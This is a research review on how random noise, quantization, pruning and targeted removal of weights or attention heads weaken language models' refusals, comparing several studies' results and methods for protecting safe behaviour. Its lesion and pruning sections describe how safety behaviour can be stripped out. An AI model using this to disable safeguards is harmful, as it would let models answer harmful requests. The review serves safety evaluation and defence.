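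Random noise also moves the weights much farther than fine-tuning does. At a noise level of 0.003, it moved Qwen2.5-7B by about 251, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its weights. Fine-tuning on Alpaca moved the model by about 3 at the higher of two learning rates, and the short harmful training moved it by only 0.071, less than a three-thousandth of the distance that random noise did. Being closer to the original than the edge of the random-noise basin is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model still refuses.

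Chen and colleagues nevertheless prove a connection between the size of the basin and the worst-case loss. Suppose that an operator adds fresh noise to the weights each time the model answers, so that each answer comes from a slightly different copy. All the possible copies form a cloud around the original weights. Fine-tuning, or any other change, shifts the center of this cloud. If the shift is small compared with the spread of the cloud, the old and new clouds largely overlap, which means that the operator is drawing from mostly the same copies as before. The average safety score then cannot fall far, whatever the direction of the shift. In symbols,

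*p*′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *D*/σ)

where *p* is the average safety score of the noisy copies before the change, *p*′ the average afterward, *D* the distance of the shift, σ the noise level and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If *p* is 0.9, a shift equal to σ leaves a score of at least 0.61, a shift of 2σ at least 0.24, and a shift of 3σ at least 0.04. A model with a wider basin tolerates a larger σ at the same *p*, and the guaranteed distance grows in proportion.

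The guarantee is weak because *D* measures the change across all the model's weights, while σ is the noise on a single weight. With a σ of 0.003, even the short harmful training moves the model about 24σ, and at that distance the formula guarantees practically nothing. The bound must hold even for the worst direction of change, so it is far more pessimistic than typical behavior.

### A gradual rise in harmful answers

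*Aligned but Fragile* reports a different pattern. The researchers applied weight noise, activation noise and quantization to Llama 3 8B and gave it requests from HarmBench, a public test set. For activation noise, they added random numbers to the hidden states, the vectors that pass between layers. They scaled the noise to the activations' usual spread, so a dose of 0.10 means noise with a tenth of that spread. They scored every answer with three judges: a classifier made for HarmBench, Llama Guard 3, and a search for standard refusal phrases. The table also gives perplexity, where lower is better, and average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks.

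| Damage | Perplexity | Accuracy | Harmful: HarmBench classifier | Harmful: Llama Guard 3 | Harmful: phrase search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weight noise 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Weight noise 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise 0.05 | 9.6 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
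| Activation noise 0.08 | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Activation noise 0.10 | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Activation noise 0.12 | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |

Even the mildest noise raised the harmful-response rate by about three or four percentage points according to every judge, and the rate kept rising as the noise increased in nearly every case. The exception was at the strongest activation noise, where going from 0.10 to 0.12 slightly lowered the rate according to the HarmBench classifier but raised it by 25 points according to Llama Guard 3.

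Results for Qwen2-7B help explain the disagreement. With 4-bit weights and activations, that model broke down completely, and its perplexity rose from 7.6 to about 3,200. The HarmBench classifier labeled none of its answers harmful, Llama Guard 3 labeled 72% harmful, and the phrase search labeled 100% harmful. The judges evidently score nonsense very differently. Llama 3 under the strongest activation noise was far more coherent than Qwen2-7B, but some of its answers may have been garbled enough to divide the judges in the same way. The rate of useful harmful answers at that noise level remains unknown.

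Refusals seem to weaken along with general ability, more or less regardless of how the researchers caused the damage. In the table, weight noise of 2 and activation noise of 0.08 both leave accuracy at about 60%, and they raise the harmful-response rate to similar levels (22% and 19% according to Llama Guard 3). Activation noise of 0.10 leaves accuracy at 56% or 57%, as does rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits, and Llama Guard 3 classifies 37% of responses as harmful in each case. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits is an exception, because it lowers accuracy no more than the mildest noise does but produces a harmful-response rate about six or seven points higher.

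This experiment does not establish that refusal is more fragile than the model's other abilities, because the result depends on which classifier judges safety. The broken Qwen2-7B still scored 31% on the ordinary tasks, presumably by guessing, so a score of about 31% represents no remaining ability. By that standard, Llama 3 lost 44% of its ability on these tasks at the strongest activation noise. It lost 59% of its safe answers according to Llama Guard 3, but only 14% according to the HarmBench classifier.

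*Aligned but Fragile* cites an earlier study of activation noise, Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025), *Noise injection systemically degrades large language model safety guardrails*, for the finding that disturbing particular intermediate layers reliably weakens safeguards. This agrees with the direction of the results in the table, but it doesn't establish whether refusals decline gradually or hold and then collapse, because they would have weakened reliably by the end in either case. *Aligned but Fragile* mainly tests a training method that makes refusals more robust.

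### One model, two shapes

Peng and colleagues found a basin in Llama 3 8B, while *Aligned but Fragile* found a gradual decline in the same model, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference. Models do differ in how they respond to noise, however. Under activation noise of 0.10, the harmful-response rate, as judged by Llama Guard 3, rose from 8% to 37% in Llama 3 but only from 31% to 33% in Qwen2-7B.

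The range of doses probably explains much of it. Peng and colleagues increased the noise until their models produced nonsense, and on such a scale a rise of a few points near the center looks flat. *Aligned but Fragile* stopped at weight noise that cost Llama 3 eight points of accuracy. Its researchers did go further with a copy to which they had given 100 extra steps of safety training. At a weight noise of 2, Llama Guard 3 judged 11% of that copy's answers harmful. At 3, it judged 38% harmful, and the phrase search also recorded a jump, from 15% to 32%. (The HarmBench classifier again recorded no rise.)

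With activation noise, the harmful-response rate measured by Llama Guard 3 also rose faster as the dose increased, from less than 1 point per 0.01 of noise at first to nearly 13 points per 0.01 at the end. The half-dose is about 0.113, where the steepness is about 1.6, three times that of a straight decline. This curve may be the beginning of a cliff, although nonsense could account for part of the steepening.

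The two sets of results cannot be placed on one axis because the studies normalized noise differently. Peng and colleagues gave each layer noise in proportion to its own weights, while *Aligned but Fragile* used noise of one absolute size throughout the model, so layers with small weights received more noise relative to their size. *Aligned but Fragile* does not specify the unit of its weight noise, but it cannot be the one Chen and colleagues used, since a level of 0.006 in *Aligned but Fragile* was enough to destroy Qwen2.5-7B's coding ability. *Aligned but Fragile* also damaged one layer of Llama 3 at a time and found that the most sensitive were layers 12, 24, 29 and 31, scattered through the upper two-thirds of the model. If absolute noise disables some layers well before others, it could cause a more gradual loss than proportional noise would, but none of these studies tested this.

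The results also depend on which requests are used. Undamaged, Llama 3 answered 0.38% of the requests in AdvBench, the set Peng and colleagues used, but between 8% and 13% of those in HarmBench. If an undamaged model answers some requests, it probably refuses others only narrowly, and a little noise is enough to make it answer those too. AdvBench requests may be so plainly harmful that the model refuses nearly all of them by a wide margin, which would keep the curve flat for longer. The system prompt that Peng and colleagues gave Llama 3 may have widened these margins further.

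The choice of judge seems to matter less for mild damage. *Aligned but Fragile* used a phrase search much like Peng and colleagues' and still found a gradual rise under weight noise, from 13% to 28%. The judges disagree enough to change the shape of the curve only under heavier damage. The two studies may describe different parts of a similar curve, which declines gently at first and steeply later. Giving both sets of requests to the same noisy copies, at noise levels up to total breakdown, would test this.

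### How steep the edge is

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* attributes to Peng and colleagues the finding that safety undergoes "step-function collapse" at the edge of the basin, with "minimal graceful degradation", and adds that models are essentially either safe or unsafe. Peng and colleagues wrote that the change was as steep as a step function, but their measurements are too coarse to show that it was one.

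Peng and colleagues used 20 steps from −0.5 to 0.5, so neighboring doses were about 0.05 apart. In the sample answers from Llama 2, refusal had already failed at −0.25, so one step is at least a fifth of the distance to failure in that direction. Chen and colleagues used finer doses for coding, and most of the collapse happened in the last third of the distance to zero. A decline of similar relative width would cover one or two of Peng and colleagues' steps and look almost vertical on their plots.

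The VISAGE scores are also evidence against a perfect step, in which every dose would give either the intact model's harmful-response rate or 100%. The formula leaves out the doses at 100%, so a perfect step would give Llama 2 a score of about 99.8. Its actual score was 85.3, so some doses must have produced rates in between, if the researchers applied the formula as written. Those rates could still have been close to 100%. Llama 2 would score about 85 if it refused just one request out of 80 at about one in seven of the counted doses and kept its intact rate at the rest.

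*Continual Safety Alignment* found a partial loss of safety when it fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmless instructions. The original model answered 2.1% of harmful requests. The fine-tuned versions answered 5.8%, 12.7% or 18.4%, depending on how the training examples were chosen, and their VISAGE scores fell from 78.5 to between 65.5 and 48.8. Fine-tuning does not move the weights in random directions, so these models may have left the basin more gradually than they would have under noise. But a model that answers 12.7% of harmful requests has kept most of its protection, so a strict division into safe and unsafe models does not fit these results.

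## Quantization and pruning done for efficiency

Unlike random noise, which researchers add to models as an experiment, compression is routine at companies. According to *The model you audit is not the model you ship* (Ferrara, 2026), almost every widely used language model has been quantized, and developers rarely repeat their safety evaluation on the compressed version. Compression also differs from noise in that engineers design it to preserve ordinary performance. Studies disagree about whether it also preserves refusals, sometimes even when they test the same model.

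### How rounding changes a weight

Quantization software usually divides a layer's weights into small groups and gives each group its own grid of allowed values. With *b* bits per weight, the grid has 2^*b* values, and the software moves each weight *w* to the nearest one:

Q(*w*) = *z* + *s* · round((*w* − *z*) / *s*)

In a simple version, *z* is the smallest weight in the group, and *s*, the gap between neighboring values, is the group's range divided by 2^*b* − 1. For example, a group with the weights −0.70, −0.13, 0.24 and 0.80 has a range of 1.5, so at 4 bits the gap is 1.5/15, or 0.1. The weight 0.24 is 9.4 gaps above the smallest weight, so the software rounds it down to 9 gaps, which gives 0.20.

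| Bits | Allowed values | Gap | 0.24 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.006 | 0.241 | +0.001 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.100 | 0.200 | −0.040 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.214 | 0.157 | −0.083 |

One unusually large weight makes the grid coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight were 2.30 instead of 0.80, the 4-bit gap would double to 0.2. Smaller groups limit this effect to fewer weights but take more memory, because each group has its own *z* and *s*. If *z* and *s* take 16 bits each and a group has 64 weights, a "4-bit" model uses 4.5 bits per weight.

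Many methods refine this procedure with calibration data, a small sample of text run through the model. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to cancel part of the rounding error. Before rounding, AWQ scales up the weights that multiply large activations so that they lose less precision. llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, has its own formats, such as Q4_K_M, which is mostly 4-bit.

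### How pruning chooses what to remove

Magnitude pruning sets the weights nearest to zero to exactly zero. Wanda, a popular alternative, also considers what each weight multiplies. It runs calibration text through the model, measures the typical size of every input to a layer, and scores each weight as

score = |weight| × size of its input

It then removes the lowest-scoring weights among those that feed the same output. The table shows four such weights.

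| Weight | Size of its input | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| −0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 |

At 50% sparsity, where half of the weights are zero, magnitude pruning would remove −0.3 and 0.1. Wanda would remove 0.5 and 0.1, and keep −0.3 because its input is large. SparseGPT, a related method, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones.

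### Why a low average error can still change refusals

Most of these methods are designed to minimize reconstruction error, the squared difference between a layer's original output and its compressed output on the calibration data. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim et al., 2025) argues that this goal is incomplete, because a model's safe behavior can get worse even while its reconstruction error and perplexity stay low.

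One reason is that calibration text contains few harmful requests. In the pruning example, Wanda removed the weight 0.5 because its input was small on ordinary text. If that input rose to 5 whenever someone made a harmful request, the weight would contribute more than any of the others on those requests, but Wanda would still remove it.

Rounding has the same problem. A layer might have one feature that is active on all text and another that is active only on harmful requests, which make up one in 1,000 calibration tokens. If rounding causes errors of *e*₁ and *e*₂ in the two features, the average squared error is about *e*₁² + 0.001 · *e*₂². With both errors at 0.05, the average is 0.0025. A method that reduces *e*₁ to 0.04 but raises *e*₂ to 0.5 lowers the average by 26%, to 0.00185, even though the error in the second feature is ten times as large.

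Averaging over tokens also hides changes. Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, so a different choice there can turn a refusal into an answer while barely affecting perplexity over a long text. Whether the choice changes depends on its margin over the alternatives. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) treats rounding as noise with an average near zero added to each margin, which flips close decisions but not confident ones. In its experiments on models' use of software tools, nearly all the quantized models' errors were ones the original models already made occasionally. This account is better at predicting how many answers will change than which way they will change, because a model that only narrowly complied with a request can flip to refusing it.

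### Four-bit models: little change or large losses

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found that ordinary quantization did little damage to safety. They tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They also tested six temperatures from 0 to 1, where temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. A panel of six language models judged about 322,000 responses from 161 configurations. At 4 bits, the harmful-response rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest loss was in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safeguards to begin with and whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

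High temperature made vulnerable models much less consistent, even where their average harmful-response rate changed little. But it did not systematically add to the effect of quantization, and the combined damage was mostly smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Q-resafe*, where every quantization method they tested weakened safe behavior. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who studied basins.) Three of their four methods also train the model, and each of those three used ten examples. The table shows the harmful-response rates for Llama 2 7B, which answered 0.3% of the AdvBench requests before quantization.

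| Method | Bits | After ten harmless examples | After ten harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 8 | 17.1% | 75.3% |
| AQLM | 4 | 18.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 8 | 15.1% | 65.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 8 | 41.7% | 83.2% |
| QLoRA | 4 | 42.3% | 85.3% |

Rounding is unlikely to be the main cause of these losses. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the gaps between allowed values 17 times as large but raises the harmful-response rate by less than two percentage points when the examples are harmless. The training is a more plausible cause, since further training can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless.

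AWQ involves no such training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested it with high-temperature sampling, which raised the intact model's harmful-response rate from 0.3% to 29.8%. With AWQ, the rate was 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits, so 4-bit AWQ accounted for only about 13 points of the 42-point increase. Most of those 13 points were already present at 8 bits, where rounding errors are tiny, so something other than rounding error may have contributed.

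Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, reported much larger losses from AWQ and GPTQ. In seven of eleven 4-bit models made with these methods, refusals of AdvBench requests fell by between 12 and 68 points, while a quality score for ordinary answers fell by less than two points or even improved. Llama 3.2 1B lost 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. A second judge relabeled a sample of 11,470 answers and confirmed all seven cases. However, the quality score of Llama 3.2 1B rose by more than eight points, which is surprising for compression. Some of the compressed models may have differed from their originals in other ways, such as the software or the prompt format.

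Medical tests also show that refusal rates can fall separately from accuracy. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on one set of medical exam questions better than any other model at 4 bits, but its refusal rate fell the most, by 17.8%.

### The same model with different rounding errors

Differences between models explain only some of this disagreement. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared several 4-bit versions of the same models and found that they behaved differently. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) audited 66 quantized variants and, by Kaya's account, found no method that was consistently the safest.

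Kaya used two tests. In the first, the model received a harmful request along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it had to continue. In the second, it answered jailbreak prompts from the beginning. Simple 4-bit rounding increased how often Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies, from 18.0% to 24.2%, but reduced how often Llama 3.2 3B complied with jailbreak prompts, from 45.0% to 34.8%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

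Kaya tested whether the size or the pattern of the rounding error mattered by calculating the error *E* for every weight and building altered models with changes of the same size. Some had random changes, and one had the rounding error with its sign reversed, so a weight that 4-bit rounding would have raised went down by the same amount. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant answers, in percentage points, on the test where each model had shifted.

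| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Random changes of the same size, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Rounding error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Random changes shifted the models in both directions and nearly canceled out on average, so the shifts after quantization came from the particular pattern of rounding error. A different 4-bit method produces a different pattern and can leave the same model's refusals unchanged. This may also explain why, in *Aligned but Fragile*, 4-bit weights weakened refusals more than noise that reduced accuracy by the same amount.

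Kaya then scaled the rounding error, adding *a* · *E* to the weights for values of *a* between −1 and 2. Compliance with harmful requests changed almost linearly, rising 4.6 points per unit of *a* in Qwen and falling 7.2 in Llama. Neither model changed suddenly, even at *a* = 2, where the 4-bit error is about as large as a 3-bit error. At half the normal error, Llama already complied 5.8 points less often, but the probability it gave to ordinary text had barely changed, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the shift.

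Llama's 4-bit version gave fewer harmful answers, but its refusal rate on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 points, so the change doesn't show that it became better at recognizing harm. The size of Qwen's shift is uncertain, because it was 19 points by human labels but 6 by the judge's. The judge tended to miss replies that reached the length limit just as they began to comply. All the human labels came from Kaya, and the three models are small.

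Two audits of Llama 3.2 3B disagree widely. With AWQ, Kadadekar found a 23-point drop in refusals, while Kaya found no significant change. With GPTQ, Kadadekar found a 21-point drop, while Kaya found that the model complied with fewer jailbreak prompts. The audits used different requests and software, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time. Both found that Q4_K_M changed refusal by less than three points in every model they tested.

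### Where refusals fail as precision falls

Testing at a single bit width shows the effect of only one level of damage. Kadadekar also tested six models in a series of llama.cpp formats with progressively fewer bits. The table gives the largest change in refusal that the main judge recorded in any model.

| Format | Largest change in refusal, in points |
|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 2.7 |
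| Q4_K_M | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 16.4 |

Removing a bit roughly doubles the gap between rounded values, and the change in refusal also roughly doubled from 3 bits to 2. The last part of the curve is therefore close to a straight line when plotted against rounding error, although it looks like a steep fall after a flat stretch when plotted against bits. The figures are maximums over different models, so they do not show how any one model fails.

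A small decision-making model in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) followed a similar curve. Rounding changed fewer than 1% of its decisions at 8 bits, about 5% at 4 bits and about 15% at 3 bits. From 6 bits to 4, the share roughly doubled with each bit removed, in proportion to the rounding gap, then tripled at 3 bits. Most of the changed decisions had small margins. According to *Sirius-Tiamat*, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that quantization shrinks the margins of language models toward zero, but in the small decision-making model it mainly shifted them downward and made them noisier.

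Compressing activations can cause sharper losses of safe behavior. Many companies quantize the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They reported that refusals collapsed below a certain bit width, which differed by up to four bits between model families, so no single setting was safe for all. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* tested seven techniques that simplify or compress activations and likewise found weaker safe behavior in ten models.

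Whether a model still works with both weights and activations at 4 bits can depend on the quantization method. When Wee and colleagues compressed Qwen2-7B this way, simple rounding raised its perplexity from 7.6 to more than 5,000. Better methods first rescale or rotate the weights and activations. A layer computes **WX**, where **W** holds its weights and **X** its inputs, and inserting a matrix **T** and its inverse gives (**WT**)(**T**⁻¹**X**). The result is the same before rounding, but a suitable **T** spreads out extreme values, so the rounded values can be spaced more closely. The best such method kept the perplexity at 8.2. Bit width is therefore a poor measure of how much damage quantization does, and a sudden collapse at 4 bits may be due more to the rounding method than to the model.

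The wording of refusals may give some warning. Kadadekar found that models that lost many refusals also began their remaining replies in more varied ways. An index based on such changes flagged all ten models whose refusals had fallen sharply while quality held up, and rated 23 of the 45 compressed models as low risk. However, Kadadekar set the index's thresholds on these same models, so it may do worse on others.

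### Does pruning have a threshold?

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that removing 10 to 20% of a model's weights with Wanda could make it more resistant to jailbreaks, while removing more made it less resistant. Resistance can therefore rise before it falls as pruning increases, so a good result at 20% sparsity is weak evidence of how the model will behave at 40%.

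Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* that quantization shifts refusals smoothly, whereas pruning has thresholds. They gave 100 harmful requests to six models, each quantized to 8 or 4 bits or magnitude-pruned to 10% or 20% sparsity. At 10% sparsity, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1 request that it had originally refused, and at 20% it answered 4. For Qwen2.5 7B, the count rose from 2 to 7.

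Two levels of sparsity and the intact model give only three points, enough to show that the curve bends but not to distinguish a threshold from smooth acceleration. Losses of 0, 1 and 4 refusals exactly fit a smooth curve in which damage grows with the square of sparsity. In three of the six models, moreover, pruning the second 10% of weights removed fewer refusals than pruning the first. The claim that quantization acts smoothly has the same weakness because it also rests on two levels.

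The figures for lost refusals also leave out requests that a model answered before compression and refused afterward. Li and colleagues report the total number of outcomes that changed in either direction, so subtracting the lost refusals from that total gives the number of new ones.

| Model | 4 bits: lost / gained | 10% pruned: lost / gained | 20% pruned: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 / 16 | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
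| Gemma 2 2B | 4 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 10 / 12 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 |

Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two examples of a threshold, refused three more requests at 20% sparsity than when intact. Across all six models, 4-bit quantization removed 34 refusals and added 46. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit quantization likewise changed the judged outcome of 3 to 10% of requests without significantly changing the overall rate. Some of the increases in refusals in the table may be false, because Li and colleagues counted any answer containing a word such as "dangerous" or "illegal" as a refusal. But their results do not show that light compression generally makes models less likely to refuse.

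Pruning whole units appears to do more damage. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio et al., 2025) tested Probe Pruning, which chooses the units to drop separately for each batch of prompts. An acceptance counted as wrong if the unpruned model refused the same request. Llama 2 7B wrongly accepted 29% of requests at a pruning ratio of 15% and 31% at a ratio of 30%, while Qwen2.5 14B wrongly accepted 6% and 17%. Most of Llama's decline came by the 15% ratio, whereas Qwen's sped up after it, so the pattern of failure differs between these models too.

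### Truthfulness, bias, privacy and toxicity

Refusal is one kind of safe behavior, and other kinds can respond differently to the same compression. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger scored compressed models on 30 sets of questions about reliability and on ordinary tasks. The table gives some of their scores as a percentage of the intact model's. The safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and willingness to answer harmless requests.

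| Model and method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety | Truthfulness | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ 4-bit | 100 | 87 | 98 | 91 | 68 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPTQ 4-bit | 100 | 81 | 84 | 93 | 77 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda 50% | 84 | 40 | 101 | 89 | 85 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AWQ 4-bit | 99 | 95 | 93 | 93 | 103 | 102 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPTQ 4-bit | 99 | 99 | 87 | 94 | 72 | 94 |
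| Qwen2.5 7B, Wanda 50% | 90 | 79 | 77 | 94 | 58 | 108 |

Wanda pruning removed most of Llama's reasoning ability without lowering its safety score, but it reduced Qwen's safety more than its reasoning. Across 17 combinations of model and method, truthfulness tended to fall along with ordinary performance, while safety was unrelated to it (rank correlation −0.04). Fairness, which covers stereotypes and biased preferences, was often the worst affected. Quantizing Llama with AWQ lowered its fairness score by a third but barely changed its knowledge score, so a developer who tested only knowledge would have missed the decline.

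More damage sometimes improved the safety score. A stricter form of pruning removes two of every four neighboring weights, a pattern that some chips can process faster. Pruning Qwen this way with Wanda reduced its reasoning score from 79 to 51 but raised its safety score from 77 to 89. This may be because a weaker model gives fewer useful answers to harmful requests. Similarly, Patel and colleagues found that as they pruned more of Llama 2, its toxicity, or abusive language, rose, peaked at a pruning ratio of 20% and then fell. They suggest that heavy pruning makes the text flatter and less coherent, which lowers the toxicity score without making the model safer.

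*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested the safety of quantized models in English, Korean and Arabic and found that it deteriorated most outside English. Methods that recalculated the rounding scale for each input were more stable than those that fixed it in advance.

### Reasoning and mixture-of-experts models

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, so small errors can accumulate. When von Rad and colleagues pruned the smallest Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, the models kept only 6 to 25% of their original scores on grade-school mathematics. Quantization lowered the smaller models' scores by up to 30%. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, held up comparatively well under pruning but comparatively badly under quantization,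 perhaps because current quantization methods suit such models poorly. These tests measured only capability, so they don't show whether refusals follow the same pattern.

*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, compressed to 2 bits, got stuck in loops in 95% of its answers when it always chose the most probable token. Nearly all its answers ran to the length limit, its accuracy was about 16%, and a higher temperature did not help. Qwen3-32B, compressed in the same way, still scored between 61% and 65%. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a gradual weakening of the model's signals from a collapse of its computation, and suggests that repairing a collapse requires rebuilding parts of the model.

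### Compression that protects safe behavior

If calibration data determines what compression preserves, better data should help. Von Rad and colleagues found that it did for reasoning in a pruned Llama model. Replacing SparseGPT's usual web text with mathematics and science questions raised the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 37% to 55%. The same change did not significantly help quantized models, and they did not test refusals.

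Wee and colleagues changed the goal of quantization instead. They used two reference models, the original with its safety training and an earlier version with pretraining only. Their method adjusts the scaling and rotation that precede rounding in order to minimize

*L* = KL(*p*_safe ‖ *p*_Q) − α · KL(*p*_pre ‖ *p*_Q)

Here *p*_Q, *p*_safe and *p*_pre are the next-token probabilities of the quantized, safety-trained and pretrained models, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term pulls the quantized model toward the safety-trained one, and the second pushes it away from the pretrained one. Wee and colleagues calculate the first term over the 500 tokens that the safety-trained model considers most probable, and the second over the 500 tokens on which the safety-trained and pretrained models differ most. They set α to 0.75. The table gives accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice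 questions about safety, with weights and activations at 4 bits.

| Model | Pretrained only | Safety-trained, intact | Best standard method | Protective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3% | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.9% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

The method recovered about half of the loss in Llama 3.1, most of a small loss in Llama 2 and a tenth of the loss in Qwen2. For Llama 2, it took 26 minutes of computing instead of 22. SafetyBench is an indirect measure, though, because a model can pick the safe option in a quiz and still answer a harmful request.

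Other methods focus on the weights that matter most for safety. After quantization, Chen, Zhang and colleagues use the original model to build a set of preferred and rejected answers, then train only those weights. They report that this restores safe behavior to about its original level. Wee and colleagues object that such repairs need extra data and lose some of the efficiency gained by quantization, because the repaired weights stay at higher precision. *Critical Weight Protection* identifies the weights that matter most for safety and fairness and preserves them during quantization, which reduced the damage without retraining.

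Patel and colleagues added a check to Probe Pruning. The software runs part of each batch of prompts a few layers ahead and compares the resulting activity with records from harmful and harmless prompts. If the activity is closer to the harmful records, the software keeps the units that are most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of the total, and chooses the rest in the usual way. At a pruning ratio of 30%, the share of wrongly accepted requests fell from 31% to 25% in Llama 2 and from 17% to 9% in Qwen2.5 14B. A harmful request whose early activity looks harmless still gets ordinary pruning.

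## Targeted removal of weights, neurons and attention heads

Pruning for efficiency removes the parts of a model that matter least for ordinary text. Researchers can also remove the parts that matter most for refusal, to find out how much of the model is needed for it. In several studies, removing a few percent of the weights or a few dozen attention heads was enough to make a model comply. In another study, removing heads that looked just as important had almost no effect. Researchers also disagree about whether the weights behind a model's safe behavior can be separated from those behind its other behavior.

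### What a lesion experiment can show

Neurologists learn what a brain region does partly from what patients lose when a lesion destroys it. A lesion experiment on a language model works in a similar way. Researchers score every component for its importance to refusal, remove the *n* highest-scoring ones, and compare the result with a copy that has lost *n* components at random. The effect specific to the chosen components is

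*E*(*n*) = *R*_random(*n*) − *R*_top(*n*)

where *R* is again the refusal rate. Without the random control, a fall in refusals might only mean that the model cannot spare *n* components of any kind.

Suppose 210 heads contribute to a refusal signal with a total strength of 100, and the model refuses as long as the signal is above 50. If ten heads contribute 8 each and the other 200 contribute 0.1 each, the model stops refusing once it loses seven of the ten strongest heads. Losing seven heads at random would weaken the signal by only about 3 on average. If all 210 heads contributed equally, the model would keep refusing until it had lost 105 of them, in any order. A large gap between the effects of targeted and random removal therefore suggests that refusal depends on a few components.

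Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, found that disabling a single attention head in Llama 2 7B could remove most of its refusals. But when they replaced all the attention weights in the safety-trained model with those from the pretrained-only version, it refused nearly as well as before. This suggests that the model needs certain heads to refuse, but that most of what it learned in safety training must be stored outside the attention weights, or at least not in them alone.

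A lesion with no effect is also hard to interpret. The component may have no role in refusal, or other components may compensate for its loss.

### Separating refusal from general ability

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, carried out lesion experiments on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Refusal is hard to isolate in such experiments because it also takes general ability. To refuse a request for steps to commit fraud, a model must understand the request, recognize that fraud is harmful and write a coherent reply. When the researchers removed the weights with the highest safety scores from the 7B model, it stopped refusing harmful requests, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks also fell from 58% to about 35%. Three of the tasks offer two options and three offer four, so guessing would give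 about 37.5%. The model was doing no better than chance, so the result doesn't show whether those weights were specific to refusal.

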